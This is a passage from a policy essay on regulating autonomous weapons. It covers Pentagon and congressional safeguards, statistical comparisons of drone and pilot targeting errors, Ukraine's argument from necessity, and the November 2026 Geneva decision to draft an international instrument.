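The policy may soon change. The president's deadline for updating the directive passed on September 3, 2026, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the Pentagon must review the text every year after the update. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops and on civilians in allied countries. He added that an enemy might deliberately trick a hastily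 built weapon into such an attack so that the host country would expel American forces. Research on adversarial patterns and decoys makes this concern reasonable, though nobody has demonstrated this kind of deception with a fielded drone.

Congress may write the safeguards into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a Senate draft that would codify the current reviews, require weapons to record how they select targets, and create a register of failures and near misses. The register could supply the counts missing from nearly all combat reports, if drones without a link can save or send their records before they explode. The House version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon.

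An approach based on testing also needs people to run the tests. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its operational test office by two thirds. In *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Eisner (2026) reports that a congressional watchdog found that AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. The projects it surveyed include some for target recognition and for seeing through camouflage. These are serious weaknesses if testing is to replace a ban, because a detector needs thousands of well-designed trials before anyone can trust a low error rate.

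### Doing as well as human soldiers

Another proposal is to permit autonomous attack once the software makes no more mistakes than people do. Soldiers get tired, frightened and angry, and they misidentify vehicles too. If a drone would kill fewer civilians than a pilot, an army that insists on the pilot accepts avoidable deaths. Article 57 also requires attackers to choose means and methods that minimise incidental harm to civilians, and a drone might one day meet that requirement better than a pilot.

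But equal error rates do not guarantee equal harm. Suppose a pilot and a drone both have 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. If reconnaissance sends the pilot to a place where half of the vehicles are military, about 98% of the vehicles the pilot selects will be military. If the drone searches the busy road on its own, 48% of the vehicles it selects will be military. A fair comparison has to include how each is used.

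The number of wrong targets hit also depends on how many attacks a force makes. Suppose pilots and autonomous drones both reach a precision of 95%. A force whose pilots make 100 attacks a week will hit about five wrong targets. If cheap autonomous drones let the same force make 10,000 attacks a week, it will hit about 500. Matching human precision therefore does not limit the total number of wrong targets hit. The higher total is not a decisive objection, because some of the additional attacks may shorten the war or replace more destructive weapons.

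Showing that a drone is better than a pilot also takes a large trial. Suppose the software wrongly reports 1% of civilian vehicles as targets and pilots wrongly report 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, testers would need to show about 2,300 civilian vehicles to the software and as many to the pilots. The published comparisons between people and software are far smaller, and they mostly concern analysts looking at other kinds of images.

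Even a convincing result would not settle the legal question, because the law requires every attacker to take feasible precautions, and software that only matched a careless unit would not be good enough. A person and a machine can also usually work together. In the example with the operator who reviews reports, the combination had a precision of 89%, much higher than the software alone. Where a link is available, autonomous attack should have to perform better than that combination.

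### Ukraine's argument from necessity

Ukraine has the strongest practical case for autonomy because Russian jamming cuts the link between pilots and drones, and the country is fighting for survival against a larger army. Andrew Hoskins, a University of Edinburgh professor who studies AI and war, says in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible".

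Official policy is more cautious than that. UNITED24 Media reports that defence ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets, although Ukraine has no official framework for autonomous weapons. Hoskins regards human verification as largely an illusion because operators come under pressure to defer to the software. If Hoskins is right, the review in the earlier example would catch few false reports. That would be a reason to give operators more time and record how often they reject a target, but it would not show that removing them is harmless.

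The argument from necessity is convincing as an account of what armies will do, but weaker as a legal argument. Additional Protocol I already takes military needs into account in its rules on feasible precautions and proportionality, and its preamble makes the rules apply whatever the origin of the conflict. Jamming can reduce how much verification is feasible, but a commander who remains in doubt about whether a person is a civilian must still treat that person as one. Any government that claimed to face an existential threat, including Russia's, could also use an exception for such threats.

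Terminal guidance also solves much of the jamming problem without autonomous target selection. Necessity therefore more easily justifies letting a drone lock on from a kilometre away than letting it search for targets with no link at all.

The case for Ukrainian autonomous attack is strongest in a strip along the front that civilians have left. The developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the drones in the unconfirmed 2024 test that "everything it sees will be killed". A drone that worked this way would have a recall and a false-positive rate of 100%, and its precision would equal the base rate, meaning the share of lawful targets among everything it saw. In a strip held by Russian troops, that share might be over 95%, but the drone would also kill every wounded or surrendering soldier it saw and any resident who had stayed behind. In a city such as Zaporizhzhia, the site of the Russian strike,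 the same rule would make nearly every attack unlawful.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Governments have agreed to write rules specifically for autonomous weapons. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers, ended a review conference in Geneva on November 21, 2026. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), they gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. The parties will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

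The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the push for a binding protocol, and campaigners count 98 states that support one or are open to negotiating it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Conference president Julien Thöni told the news agency AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" but accepted "elaborate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

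Russia is right that the duties to verify targets, resolve doubt and cancel mistaken attacks already apply to a drone's users. But those duties do not specify how an army should test a detector, how many civilian vehicles the test should include or what records a drone must keep. New rules could cover all of this without setting a universal error rate. For example, they could require states to measure false alarms separately for each environment and to repeat the tests after retraining.

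The experts will start from elements their group has already drafted, which the ICRC in August 2026 called a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a binding treaty. Thöni told AFP that the next stage should establish which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which it allows under regulation. The consensus rule will still apply when the drafting ends, so the United States or Russia could again block a binding protocol. If one were adopted despite their doubts, it would bind only the states that joined it.
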